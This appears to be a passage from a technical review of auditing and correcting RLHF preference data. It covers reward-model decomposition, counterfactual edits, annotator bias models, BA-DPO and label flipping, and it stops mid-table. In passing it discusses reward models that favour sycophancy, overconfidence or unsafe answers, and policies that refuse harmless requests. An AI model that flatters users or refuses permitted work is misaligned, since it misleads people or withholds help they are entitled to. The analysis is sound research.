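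A principle that fits the labels on thousands of new pairs may still not be the reason annotators chose as they did. Findeis and colleagues stress that very different constitutions can fit the same labels equally well, and that their method can't tell which one, if any, the annotators used. They still think a harmful principle that fits the data is worth investigating, because a reward model could learn it even if the annotators never used it. The same uncertainty affects the GPT-4o feature extractor that Kim and colleagues use for online training.

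### Comparing inferred reasons with people's own

One way to test inferred reasons is to ask annotators why they made a choice and compare their answers. The best evidence of this kind comes from the Community Alignment comparison, in which annotators' written explanations matched active WIMHF features far more often than inactive ones. The matches were spread across the features, each of which matched at least 32 of the 5,000 explanations. But the features came from an SAE, so the comparison doesn't test whether a language model can guess the reason from a pair and its label.

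*Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) comes closer to testing a language model's guesses. Participants read two responses, learned that most people preferred the first, and selected possible reasons from a list. The researchers then measured how often participants selected GPT-4o's reason. Because the participants were explaining other people's choices, they and GPT-4o could agree on a plausible reason and both be wrong about why the original annotators chose as they did. In a better test, annotators would choose a response, immediately give their reason, and later judge a version of the pair without the difference they cited.

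### Principal components of a reward model

A trained reward model is another source of features. Its last layer usually computes the reward as $w^\top\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ is the model's internal representation of the prompt $x$ and response $y$, and $w$ is a vector of learned weights. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, replace the single $w$ with many. For each preference pair, they compute the difference $z=\phi(x,y_w)-\phi(x,y_l)$ between the representations of the chosen and rejected responses, then apply PCA to all the differences. Each direction PCA finds becomes a separate reward head, and together the heads form a Decomposed Reward Model.

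PCA hardly uses the labels, so these directions need not represent different human preferences. It works from the products $zz^\top$, and swapping the chosen and rejected responses turns $z$ into $-z$, which leaves the product unchanged. The labels affect only the average of $z$, which PCA normally subtracts first. The directions are therefore much closer to what WIMHF calls measurable preferences than to expressed ones.

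Luo and colleagues argue that preference learning and PCA are related. They approximate $1-\sigma(u)$ as $\tfrac12+cu$ for small $u$, assume that $z$ averages zero, and derive $\Sigma w=\tfrac{2\lambda}{c}w$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix and $\lambda>0$ is the strength of a penalty on large weights. This has the same form as the equation that defines principal components, but the logistic function gives $c=-\tfrac14$, so the eigenvalue $\tfrac{2\lambda}{c}$ would be negative. A covariance matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so the only solution is $w=0$. This makes sense because when the differences $z$ average zero, preference learning has no overall direction to find.

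The method can still work in practice because new users supply the missing information in a few labelled examples. The method then puts more weight on the heads that predict those labels. Luo and colleagues tested this with five examples for each of five attributes, such as humour and scientific rigour. The table gives the average accuracy. Where they tested two types of random head, it uses the better one.

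| Source of $\phi$ | One trained head | 100 random heads | 100 PCA heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B reward model | 71.4% | 84.8% | 90.0% |
| Llama3-8B reward model | 84.4% | 87.5% | 93.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B language model | 74.6% | 63.0% | 79.6% |

PCA heads did best each time, but with the Gemma-2B reward model, random directions achieved 72% of the PCA heads' improvement. Much of the benefit with that model came from having many heads and using five examples to choose among them. The single trained head was not adapted using these examples.

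The heads are hard to use for auditing annotators. Some did well on particular attributes; with Gemma-2B, one head reached 96% on humour and 80% on user-friendliness. But it's unclear what such a head measures, and Luo and colleagues didn't examine the heads individually. Their 550,000 pairs also combined human labels with labels from GPT models, so even a clear pattern couldn't be attributed to people. Decomposed Reward Models are better suited to adapting a reward to a new user than to explaining existing labels.

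### A sparse autoencoder inside the reward model

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, make the components easier to name. They first train an SAE on a Llama 3 model's activations on ordinary web text. They then remove the layers above the SAE, freeze its encoder, and train the rest on 80,000 preference pairs. In the resulting model, SARM, the reward is a weighted sum of feature activations, $r=\sum_i w_i z_i$. GPT-4o describes each feature based on passages that activate it.

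For example, a feature described as "harmful actions and advice" had a negative weight, and one described as "ethical considerations" had a positive weight. As with WIMHF, the descriptions need checking. One of the three passages listed for "ethical considerations" is "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask", which is a polite way to end an answer. If that passage is typical, the feature's positive weight is partly a reward for politeness.

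This structure didn't reduce accuracy. The 4-billion-parameter SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, slightly above GPT-4.1's 72.3. Replacing its SAE with a random layer of the same size reduced the score to 68.4.

Because the reward is a sum, SARM shows exactly how much each feature contributed to a score. But this explains only the model's scoring, which may not reflect the annotators' reasons. Suppose annotators rejected the rental answer because it ignored the formal event. A reward model could fit the same label by penalising sustainability, second-hand clothes or a lecturing tone, and which of these it penalised would depend on its base model and the other training pairs. For example, Fein and colleagues' Skywork models shared a training pipeline but followed users' wrong suggestions at quite different rates.

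For a developer about to train a policy, what the reward model learned from the labels may matter more than the annotators' reasons for them, because the policy will be optimised against the reward model. SARM also lets researchers change a feature's weight and measure the effect. Zhang, Shi and colleagues did this with the feature most associated with safe responses in one dataset. On RewardBench 2, scores for the preferred responses to safety prompts rose, while other scores barely moved. A larger positive weight is bound to raise the reward wherever the feature is active, so the useful result is that a feature chosen on one dataset was active mainly on the intended responses in another.

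## Deciding whether a feature marks an error, a taste or a disagreement

A feature that predicts annotators' choices may mark an error, a taste the model should learn, or a point on which annotators disagree. To narrow down which it is, an auditor can test whether the feature causes the choices, whether its effect depends on the prompt, and whether the effect differs between annotators. These tests need information that a plain list of prompts, responses and labels doesn't contain. Even with that information, someone has to decide what the model should prefer.

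### Changing one feature and asking again

The most direct way to test whether a feature causes a preference is to edit only that feature and ask people to choose again. For the outfit record, an auditor might add a sentence about sustainable fabrics to the tuxedo answer and have new annotators compare the two versions. If most of them prefer the original, the added sentence must be the reason.

But the sentence also makes the answer longer and takes it off topic, so annotators may not be objecting to sustainability. Adding an equally long sentence about the history of the tuxedo instead would help to separate these explanations. If annotators prefer the original to each edited version equally often, they probably dislike digressions in general.

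Removing a feature can be harder than adding one. For example, the rental answer recommends renting and thrift shopping because they are eco-friendly. If we delete "eco-friendly", the unusual recommendation remains, but if we delete the recommendation, almost nothing is left of the answer.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) defines the ideal edit as the answer that would have existed if one attribute had been different and all other background factors had stayed the same. This ideal includes the attribute's own effects on the text, so an answer rewritten as a list may legitimately become longer. Because nobody can produce such an answer exactly, the method uses approximations written by a language model to train a reward model.

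Language models tend to change more of a text than they are instructed to. In an example from *RATE* (2024), GPT-4o rewrites negative film reviews as positive ones. A reader can tell whether the sentiment changed but may miss small changes in grammar or tone. *RATE* checks for these by having the model rewrite each text back to its original sentiment and comparing the reward with that of the original text. If the rewrites changed only the sentiment, the two rewards should match.

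Suppose a negative review has a reward of 2.0, its positive rewrite has 3.5, and a second rewrite that makes it negative again has 2.6. Rewriting has apparently added 0.6 through polish alone. If both rewrites are equally polished, the effect of sentiment is 3.5 − 2.6 = 0.9, not 1.5. This check can still miss a side effect that the second rewrite undoes, such as exclamation marks added in the positive version and then removed.

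Narrower edits may reduce the problem. *RewardExplainer* (2026) first checks whether a feature applies to a response and finds the passage that shows it, then adds or removes the feature there. Two language models score the edits on 50 response pairs from 1 to 10 for changing the feature and preserving the rest. GPT-5-mini, one of the two, also writes the edits, so its scores are less independent than the other model's.

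*RATE* and *RewardExplainer* test their edits on reward models, which can score thousands of rewrites cheaply. Running the same tests on people costs much more. An auditor needs nearly 800 comparisons per feature for an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 55%. Testing all 98 predictive features that Movva and colleagues found would take over 75,000 new judgements, so a realistic audit would test only the most worrying ones.

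A feature is easy to edit without changing anything else when it is separate from the rest of the text. Ferrara and colleagues built a dataset of signed responses in which some pairs contained the same response under two different names. These pairs gave an estimate of 0.95 log-odds for the simulated annotators' average bias towards woman-coded names, close to the true value of 1.0. The estimate from all pairs whose names differed in gender was only 0.71, because the responses in many of these pairs also differed in quality. A correlation can therefore be weaker than the real bias, as well as appear where there is no bias.

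### Why features that cause nothing still matter

A reward model can fit the labels using a feature that didn't influence annotators, as the rental answer showed. Correlational features like those of Movva and colleagues are therefore worth checking even if they caused none of the choices.

An auditor can find out which of the annotators' preferences a reward model has learned by comparing how the annotators and the model rate the same edits.

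| Editing the feature changes annotators' choices | Editing the feature changes the reward | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The model has learned a real preference, which could be a taste or a shared error |
| No | Yes | The model is using the feature as a stand-in for something else |
| Yes | No | The model has missed a real preference |
| No | No | The feature only accompanies whatever decided the choices, though another model trained on the same labels might still learn it |

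The second row is the clearest case for a correction, since the reward depends on something that annotators don't care about. The first row is harder to judge because annotators may choose a longer answer for its length, and the test can't show whether they are right to do so.

### When the right answer depends on the prompt

An average effect can hide that a feature suits some prompts and not others. Movva and colleagues give this explanation for the low win rate (about 33%) of sustainability content in Community Alignment.

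The examples about formal wear and building a website support this reading well. But in the example about what is driving the growth of remote work, the rejected response mentions the environmental benefits of less commuting, which may not be a main factor but does address the question.

Movva and colleagues also found that the preference against sustainability varied significantly with annotators' politics and country. This suggests that irrelevance isn't the whole explanation, because if it were, politics shouldn't make much difference. They conclude only that a lack of concern for the environment is probably not the *primary* reason, and the evidence is consistent with that.

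A more direct test would be to mark each prompt as relevant to sustainability ($c=1$) or not ($c=0$), then add an interaction term to the regression:

$$\log\frac{P(A\succ B)}{1-P(A\succ B)} = w\,\Delta f + v\,c\,\Delta f + \gamma\,\Delta\ell,$$

where $\Delta f$ and $\Delta\ell$ are the differences in sustainability and length. The effect is $w$ where sustainability is irrelevant and $w+v$ where it is relevant. A negative $w$ with a positive $w+v$ would mean that annotators were judging relevance sensibly.

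Movva and colleagues don't report such a split, and the overall win rate can't substitute for it. If sustainability won 70% of comparisons on relevant prompts and 33% on the rest, but relevant prompts made up only 5% of the total, the overall win rate would be just 35%. With so few relevant prompts, the estimate of $v$ would also be imprecise. Developers could collect more of them, which would give a reward model data it could use to learn to distinguish the two situations, without changing any existing label.

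HH-RLHF raises a different problem, because whether a preference is an error can depend on the prompt. Responses that express uncertainty or deflect the question win about 43% of comparisons with more direct ones, and responses that give advice instead of asking a clarifying question win about 53%. The annotators are surely right to prefer an answer without a disclaimer when the question is how to boil an egg. But somebody who asks whether their chest pain is serious may need to hear that a chatbot can't tell, or to answer a question about other symptoms.

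The description of the first feature, "expresses uncertainty/deflects instead of a direct answer", covers both honest doubt and evasion, so we can't tell from the average which one annotators disliked. Movva and colleagues worry that a model could learn to avoid all uncertainty instead of learning to be helpful where possible. They connect this to earlier evidence that training on HH-RLHF makes models more overconfident. Under the assumptions of the earlier drift calculation, a 43% win rate could cut expressions of uncertainty from 20% of responses to about 1.5% in one round at $\beta=0.1$.

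Clarifying questions have a further disadvantage in pairwise comparisons. Their benefit comes in the next response, which the annotator hasn't seen when choosing.

Results from PRISM suggest that a moderate amount of hedging is best. Its annotators marked down responses that gave definitive opinions (by 8 points) and responses that wouldn't give any opinion on a controversial topic (by 14). An auditor looking for errors in the HH-RLHF labels would therefore need someone to judge, prompt by prompt, whether the uncertainty was justified. Doctors could do this for the question about chest pain.

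### What votes can't settle

An auditor may show that lists cause annotators to prefer a response for most kinds of prompt. Because of the limit that Ferrara and colleagues proved, the auditor still can't tell from the votes whether lists make responses better or annotators overrate lists.

In their model, annotator $k$ prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

$$\sigma\big(r(y_1)-r(y_2)+\theta_k\,[f(y_1)-f(y_2)]\big),$$

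where $r$ is the true quality of a response, $f$ is 1 if it has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and $\theta_k$ is how much the annotator overrates the feature. Now add any number $c$ to the quality of every response with the feature, and subtract $c$ from every annotator's $\theta_k$. The two changes cancel, so all the probabilities stay the same.

For example, suppose Ana chooses as if a list adds 0.9 to a response's reward, and Ben as if it adds 0.3. Any of these explanations fits their votes perfectly:

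| True value of a list | Ana's bias | Ben's bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | −0.6 |

Ana's bias is always 0.6 higher than Ben's. A developer can establish such differences from votes if the annotators have judged some of the same list-versus-no-list pairs, or are linked through other annotators who have. But the developer can't establish the average level of bias from votes, and needs that average to know how much to correct.

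*Reward Bias Substitution* by Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a more general definition. It calls a feature *spurious* if the average true reward doesn't depend on it once the prompt and all the other listed features are fixed. Applying this definition requires knowing the true reward, which preference data alone can't determine because many different reward functions can explain the same data, however large the dataset.

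The definition also depends on which other features are on the list. If longer answers are better because they are more complete, length counts as relevant to quality when completeness isn't on the list, but may turn out to be spurious once completeness is added. The prompts matter too, since sustainability could be spurious in a test set about formal wear and relevant in one about household energy.

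Splitting a feature into finer ones, such as length into useful length and padding, requires information from outside the votes. Lamparth and colleagues mention interventions, gold-standard labels, and the assumption that some relationship holds across different settings. Checking citations against their sources provides one such gold-standard label. Some other features can be classified without any data. Where a response appears on the screen has no bearing on its quality, so Arena can safely treat a preference for the left side as a bias.

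In the remaining cases, whoever chooses a feature to correct decides what the votes left open. Lamparth and colleagues note that targeting a feature amounts to declaring it spurious. Ferrara and colleagues call the decision normative and say that the people it affects should be involved. They also suggest estimating the average bias from a small set of judgements by annotators known to be unbiased. This could work for factual accuracy, where experts can demonstrate their competence, but it is much less clear who would be an unbiased judge of whether an answer should use lists.

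### Measuring disagreement between annotators

If nobody can say whether lists are better, it may be more useful to know whether annotators agree about them. Movva and colleagues measure this with a *random-slopes model*, which extends the usual regression by giving each annotator $a$ their own coefficient for a feature $j$:

$$P(A\succ B)=\sigma\big(\alpha+\beta_{j,a}\,z_j+\gamma\,\Delta\ell\big),\qquad \beta_{j,a}\sim\mathcal{N}(\beta_j,\tau_j^2).$$

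Here $z_j$ is the difference between the responses on the feature, in standard deviations. $\beta_j$ is the average slope for the whole dataset (unrelated to the $\beta$ of the KL penalty), and $\tau_j$ describes how much annotators' slopes vary around it. If $\tau_j$ were zero, all annotators would have the same preference.

Movva and colleagues estimated the model on Community Alignment, which includes annotator IDs. They first fitted a separate regression for each annotator with at least 200 judgements. The slopes would vary somewhat by chance even if everyone agreed, so they then estimated $\tau$, the standard deviation of the slopes after allowing for sampling error. For example, if the slopes had a standard deviation of 0.50 and a typical standard error of 0.27, $\tau$ would be about $\sqrt{0.50^2-0.27^2}=0.42$.

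The table shows the five features with the largest $\tau$ and one of those with the smallest. The last column gives the share of annotators whose slope has the opposite sign from the average. Movva and colleagues report the 18% figure, and the other shares follow from the model's normal distribution.

| Feature | Average slope | Spread ($\tau$) | Opposite preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose instead of an itemised list | −0.37 | 0.42 | 18% |
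| Prose without an outline or letter template | −0.25 | 0.22 | 13% |
| Direct, practical suggestions | 0.39 | 0.22 | 4% |
| Emphasis on sustainability | −0.28 | 0.22 | 10% |
| Cultural or spiritual reflections | −0.26 | 0.21 | 11% |
| No discussion of food | 0.02 | 0.07 | 39% |

Annotators disagreed most, by a wide margin, about whether prose or lists are better. On average they strongly preferred lists, but nearly one in five preferred prose. A single reward model trained on these labels would learn to favour lists for everyone.

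The share with the opposite preference can be misleading on its own. For discussion of food, 39% of annotators lean the opposite way from the average, but hardly anyone has a strong preference either way. The shares also depend on the assumption that slopes follow a normal distribution. If annotators fell into two distinct camps, the true share that prefers prose could be quite different from 18%.

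The ranking of features by $\tau$ seems fairly reliable. Two standard estimation methods produced almost the same ranking (a rank correlation of 0.97), and the rankings from separate halves of the annotator pool were similar (0.77). However, all of these annotators had made at least 200 judgements, and their tastes may differ from those of people who annotate less.

Movva and colleagues also tested whether preferences varied between demographic groups. The preference for lists varied with age, education and gender, while the preference about cultural or spiritual reflections varied most clearly with politics. They report significance levels but not the sizes of the differences, so some differences could be small. The regressions also treat every choice as independent even though each annotator made many, which tends to make differences between groups look more certain than they are.

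Annotators can disagree because some of them are wrong. If half of a group open the citations and the other half only count them, their slopes for irrelevant citations will differ, but the half that only counts them is making a mistake. A large $\tau$ is a warning against averaging the labels, but the votes aren't enough to decide whether to treat the difference as a matter of taste.

### Personalising some features and not others

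Developers can respond to differences in taste by adapting the reward to each user. Movva and colleagues propose doing this only for features that people disagree about and that seem safe to personalise. Formatting meets both conditions. Sustainability is among the features in the table that people disagree about most, but adapting to users' political views could create an echo chamber.

To test the idea, they fitted a general preference model to annotators who had made relatively few judgements. For each of the more active annotators, they then used between 1 and 16 conversations to adjust the slope for prose and lists, keeping the other slopes fixed. The adjustment has a prior centred on zero with standard deviation $\tau$, so a few unusual choices can't move it far. Suppose an annotator's own choices suggest their slope is 1.0 above the average, with a standard error of 0.5. With $\tau=0.42$,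 the model would raise the slope by only about 0.41, from −0.37 to 0.04.

With 16 conversations, this improved the AUC on the annotator's other conversations by up to 1.1%. When only a few conversations were available, it helped to choose those whose responses differed most in their use of prose and lists.

The gain is statistically significant but small, which is expected because only one feature was adjusted and most annotators share the majority's preference on it. Movva and colleagues acknowledge that black-box personalisation may achieve more, but say that developers can't see which preferences it is adapting to. Their experiment tested only predictions of annotators' choices, not whether people would be happier with the responses of a model trained on the personalised rewards.

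### A bias coefficient for each annotator

Ferrara and colleagues use annotators' individual biases during training. Their method, Bias-Adjusted DPO (BA-DPO), adds the $\theta_k$ term from their model of voting to the DPO loss:

$$-\log\sigma\big(u+\theta_k\,[f(y_w)-f(y_l)]\big),$$

where $u$ is the usual DPO margin between the chosen and rejected responses. Training fits the policy and the bias coefficients together, and only the policy goes on to generate responses.

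The extra term changes how much the policy learns from each choice. Suppose an annotator has a bias of 1 towards lists, and the policy's margin is zero. Standard DPO would give the choice a weight of 0.5. If the annotator picks the response with the list, BA-DPO reduces the weight to 0.27, because the bias already explains much of the choice. If the annotator picks the other response despite the bias, the weight rises to 0.73.

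The votes don't determine the average bias, so the method needs another way to set it. By default, training starts with every $\theta_k$ at zero and the policy at the reference model. In the experiments, the bias coefficients then accounted for most of the shared preference for the feature, so the policy's rate of using it stayed closer to the reference model's. A developer can also set a target, such as using two groups of names equally often.

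Ferrara and colleagues tested one version with a single coefficient for all annotators and another with a shared average plus an individual adjustment for each annotator. The table shows the results for the 0.5-billion-parameter model, with the simulated annotators in the first two rows and real annotators from MultiPref in the last two.

| Measure | Reference | DPO | BA-DPO, one coefficient | BA-DPO, individual coefficients |
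|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a woman-coded name | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Probability of a black-coded name | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Average length in tokens | 289 | 385 | 341 | 335 |
| Accuracy gap related to length | – | 0.126 | 0.019 | 0.001 |

The accuracy gap is how much better the policy's implicit reward predicts held-out labels when the responses differ greatly in length than when they don't. A gap near zero suggests that the policy no longer relies on annotators' preference for length.

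BA-DPO removed 81% to 95% of the planted biases across the two main models. The annotators with planted biases voted by the formula BA-DPO assumes, so the test favoured it. On MultiPref it removed about half of the extra length, but nobody knows how much of that extra length was unjustified. The smaller model's length coefficient settled at about 0.8, compared with 0.99 when every win by a longer response counts as bias, so BA-DPO apparently attributed some of those wins to quality.

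Individual coefficients made almost no difference to the policy, because it is trained without information about who cast each vote and can only learn what annotators have in common. They described the annotators much better, correlating with the planted biases at 0.95 or higher. For black-coded names, they predicted 75% of held-out votes on pairs that differed in this feature, compared with 65% for the single coefficient.

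The simulated annotators disagreed about black-coded names. One group, 20 of the 60 annotators, leaned slightly against them, which partly hid the other two groups' bias towards them. The average bias was 1.13, but the votes on otherwise identical responses gave an estimate of 0.70. In the smaller model, BA-DPO removed less of this bias than of the bias towards woman-coded names.

Methods designed to handle disagreement among annotators don't necessarily remove a shared bias. Ferrara and colleagues also tried Group-DRO, which gives more weight to the groups of annotators whose votes the model fits worst. It removed only 4% to 18% of the planted biases, because reweighting groups has little effect on a preference that most of them share.

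### Biases that come and go

Random slopes and BA-DPO both assume that an annotator's preferences stay the same. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, by Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, suggests that they may shift with the annotator's state, such as the strain of reading distressing material for hours. It hypothesizes that annotators under sustained strain prefer responses that offer immediate, unconditional emotional validation and that delay advice.

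Suppose strain affects a fifth of the labels and makes annotators 15 percentage points more likely to choose the validating response. That response's overall win rate would then rise from 50% to 53%. This corresponds to a reward gap of 0.12, which would multiply the odds of such a response by 3.3 in an optimal policy at $\beta=0.1$. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured the effect.

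Measures of agreement could miss this bias if annotators worked under similar conditions and shifted in the same direction. Shared conditions also make a dataset less informative than its size suggests. If 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200, and judgements within a group have a correlation of 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent annotators. Standard errors calculated without accounting for this correlation would be too small by a factor of about 4.6.

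Such a state could look like a lasting taste in the random-slopes model. An annotator's slope would include the effect of strain that lasted throughout the project, and would average over strain that came and went. An auditor would need to check whether the same person's choices drift during a session or after a run of distressing prompts, and whether the drift remains after controlling for prompt topic, the models that wrote the responses, and any changes to the instructions.

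So far, the evidence that strain on annotators affects preference data is indirect. Reports document sustained psychological strain among content moderators and safety labellers, but much less is known about the people who compare responses for RLHF. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions and plan a pilot study, but have no results yet. The pilot would measure emotional validation in 3,000 responses from three successive training stages of one Tulu 3 model. It could test whether the measurements are reliable and detect differences between prompts and training stages, but not whether strained annotators caused those differences.

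### The missing records

Most preference datasets lack the information about annotators that these methods need.

| Method | Information needed about annotators |
|---|---|
| Random slopes and selective personalisation | An ID for each annotator and many choices by the same person |
| Comparisons between groups | Characteristics such as age, country or politics |
| BA-DPO with one coefficient | None |
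| BA-DPO with individual coefficients | An ID for each annotator, and pairs that several annotators have judged |
| Rater-state audit | An ID, the time of each choice and previous tasks, and ideally workload and breaks |

Community Alignment provides annotator IDs and demographic details, and Ferrara and colleagues describe MultiPref as one of the few public datasets with IDs. They know of none that combines IDs with responses carrying markers of gender or race, so they simulated the annotators for that experiment. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, the time of each choice is often available, but records of what annotators had seen before usually aren't. Without IDs, an auditor could still look for sudden changes in the labels over time, but couldn't tell whether annotators had changed their preferences or been replaced.

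Publishing more of this information would put annotators' privacy at risk. Ferrara and colleagues recommend treating both the IDs and the estimated biases as personal data, because coefficients for gender- or race-coded names effectively record each annotator's apparent prejudices.

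## Correcting the labels

A developer who decides that annotators wrongly reward a feature can drop the affected pairs, give them less weight in training, flip their preference labels, or leave them unchanged and add new pairs that break the association between the feature and the preferred response. All four methods rely on feature labels, but mistakes in those labels do more damage with some methods than with others.

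### What each operation assumes

A developer who drops a pair has to assume only that its vote is more likely to mislead than to help, so a mistaken flag removes only one good record. But if the developer drops every pair containing a refusal, the dataset will have no preferences about refusals, and the reward model's score for a refusal would depend mostly on its base model.

Down-weighting flagged votes keeps some of their information, which makes sense when the developer is unsure whether the flags are right. BA-DPO similarly gives less weight to votes that agree with an annotator's estimated bias. But a down-weighted vote still pushes the reward model toward the original label, so if most of the flagged votes are wrong, down-weighting only limits the harm.

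Flipping a preference assumes the most, because the feature label has to be right and the rejected response has to be the better one. The second assumption can fail because an annotator may choose the better response for a bad reason.

A developer can add pairs even if no existing vote is wrong. But the two responses in each new pair should differ only in the intended feature, and the developer has to know which one should win.

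Suppose a developer flags 1,000 pairs as votes for an unsafe answer over a justified refusal, and 20% of the flags are wrong. In those 200 pairs, the model refused a harmless question, such as how to kill a frozen computer process, and voters rightly preferred the answer. Suppose the dataset also has 300 unflagged pairs of this kind, and voters chose the answer in 270 of them.

| Operation on the 1,000 pairs | Harmful requests: votes for refusing | Harmless requests: votes for answering | Reward gap in favour of answering harmless requests |
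|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 800 | 470 of 500 (94%) | 2.75 |
| Reduce weight to a quarter | 0 of 200 | 320 of 350 (91%) | 2.37 |
| Drop | No pairs left | 270 of 300 (90%) | 2.20 |
| Flip | 800 of 800 | 270 of 500 (54%) | 0.16 |

Flipping fixes the labels on harmful requests, but it nearly eliminates the preference for answering harmless ones. The 20% error rate has such a large effect because the mistakes all involve the same kind of prompt. These figures hold only if the reward model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones. If it couldn't, it would learn to favour refusing in general, because refusals would be preferred in 79% of the 1,300 pairs.

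Errors in the feature label also combine with errors in judging whether the annotators were wrong. Suppose the label "honest uncertainty" is right for 80% of flagged pairs, and annotators were wrong to reject the uncertain answer in 70% of those correctly labelled pairs. Flipping the preference in every flagged pair would then be sure to correct a mistake in only 56% of them. Reading a random sample of 100 flagged pairs before training would reveal a problem this large.

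*Clean First, Align Later* (2025), a benchmark of methods for cleaning preference data, found that removing unreliable pairs worked better than flipping their labels. Smaller, cleaner datasets could also outperform larger, noisier ones. The benchmark had no ground truth for which labels were correct, so it compared the models trained on the cleaned data. However, it covers unreliable feedback in general, and flipping should work better when the developer knows which way the votes are biased.

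### Flipping votes against refusals in Chatbot Arena

Movva and colleagues tried flipping labels in the Chatbot Arena votes. The refusal feature is active in 16% of pairs and lowers a response's win rate by 31 points. Two related features also lower the win rate: cautious, noncommittal framing (−21 points) and avoiding sexual roleplay or descriptions (−14). The last effect didn't change when the researchers removed every pair with an explicit refusal, so voters weren't simply annoyed at being refused.

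To remove those pairs, they had a language model look for explicit refusals, which it found in 8.8% of the dataset. If that count is right, at least 45% of the pairs in which the refusal feature is active contain no explicit refusal, so flipping every pair with the feature active would have been a mistake. Movva and colleagues flipped only the pairs with the strongest activations, up to 1,000.

They describe these as correct refusals of toxic requests, but don't report an error rate. One of their four published examples is debatable. A user asked for an interview with a plane crash survivor who had apparently eaten the other passengers. One model refused, the other wrote the interview, and the voter chose the one that wrote it. Some developers would consider this acceptable dark humour and wouldn't want to flip the vote.

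The researchers trained a reward model from Llama-3.2-3B on the original votes and again after flipping some of them, then tested both versions on RewardBench 2, where guessing gives 25% accuracy. The model trained on the original votes scored 8.9% on the safety questions, so far below chance that it must have learned to prefer unsafe responses. Flipping 1,000 pairs raised the safety score to 46.2%, while performance on the other questions, including maths and instruction following, stayed within the original model's 95% confidence interval.

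This is a large improvement from a small change to the data, though the corrected model still gets more than half of the safety questions wrong. Movva and colleagues didn't compare flipping the labels with dropping the same pairs, so some of the gain may come from removing the bad votes rather than reversing them. They also don't report separately whether the corrected model favours refusing harmless requests, a problem that mistaken flips would cause.

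They didn't train a policy on the corrected reward either, so the experiment shows that flipping labels changed how the reward model ranks existing responses, but not that it would make a chatbot safer. Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on a fixed set of responses can't show whether a correction worked or moved the problem to another feature.

Movva and colleagues also recalculated Arena's model ratings with the 1,000 flipped votes. The ratings use the Elo scale, on which a 50-point lead corresponds to an expected win rate of 57%. Ratings changed by at least 50 points for 16 of 30 models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, while Llama 4 Maverick fell five places. Shifts this large from 1,000 votes suggest that the flipped pairs were concentrated among certain models, or that some models had few votes.

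Flipping labels also makes the ratings harder to interpret, because they then combine what voters preferred with what the researchers think voters should have preferred. The adjusted ratings may be a better guide to which model to deploy, but they no longer measure popularity. Arena's style adjustments, by contrast, estimate how much voters like formatting without changing any votes.

### Adding pairs in which the feature loses

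In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) added new pairs without changing the existing labels. They studied five features that reward models may overvalue: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, they had a language model rewrite answers to about 100 questions to exaggerate it. They then used the second rewrite from *RATE* to cancel out other changes introduced by the rewriting. Three people judged each pair, and their majority vote served as the standard.

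Four reward models and three language models acting as judges preferred the exaggerated version more than 60% of the time. On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. Disagreement was above 50% for vagueness and jargon but about 15% for structure, which people liked too. The language model judges chose the sycophantic answer about 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about 50% of the time.

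Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 pairs from the dataset used to train all four reward models. When only one response had list structure, it won 65.5% of the time. When only one had jargon, it won just 54.4% of the time. On the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's. The reward models may have turned weak patterns in the labels into strong preferences, though base models could also have contributed.

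The researchers looked for training pairs in which neither response showed the feature. They had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected response to add it, and kept the original winner as the preferred response. They then mixed in some ordinary Chatbot Arena pairs to keep the data from becoming too unusual, and fine-tuned the reward models on the result.

| Disagreement with the human majority | Change after fine-tuning |
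|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 points |
| Jargon | −17.1 points |
| Length | −3.4 points |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 points (40.6% to 44.4%) |
| Structure | +4.7 points (12.6% to 17.3%) |
| Average | −6.9 points (39.4% to 32.5%) |

The average gap between how often the models preferred the exaggerated version and how often people did also fell, from 20.5 to 10.0 points, and scores on RewardBench barely changed. The smaller changes in the table could be noise, since there were only 100 pairs per feature. But Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the two increases to overcorrection, because the original models already favored structure about as often as people did and favored sycophancy less often.

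The new pairs are likely to overcorrect because the feature appears only in the losing response. Training on them leads a reward model to penalise the feature rather than ignore it. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues used the reverse design to create a preference for lists. Training a model to ignore a feature requires pairs in which the feature appears about equally often in winning and losing responses.

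Using a human majority as the standard causes a separate problem for sycophancy. If people like flattery more than they should, a reward model that corrects for this will disagree with them more often, and the test will count that as a failure. Comparing a reward model with a human majority can show that it exaggerates people's preferences, but not that it has corrected an error people share.

*Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* uses a more varied set of new pairs, in which either length or content differs while the other stays similar. The pairs with similar lengths train the reward model to judge content when length can't help. Unlike Movva and colleagues or Bharadwaj and colleagues, the researchers also trained a policy, and they report that its answers became more concise and focused. However, experiments with length balancing show that shorter answers aren't necessarily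 better.

### The cost of balancing length

Length balancing removes pairs until the longer response wins about as often as the shorter one. In an early test by Singhal and colleagues on Stack Exchange answers, it weakened the correlation between length and reward, and the trained policy wrote shorter answers that simulated annotators preferred to the starting model's. But on RLCD, the correlation remained strong after balancing.

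Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, measured this drawback more closely. They balanced the WebGPT dataset so that length differences were symmetric in 10-token steps, then trained reward models and policies from Vicuna-7B.

| Measure | Original data | Balanced data |
|---|---|---|
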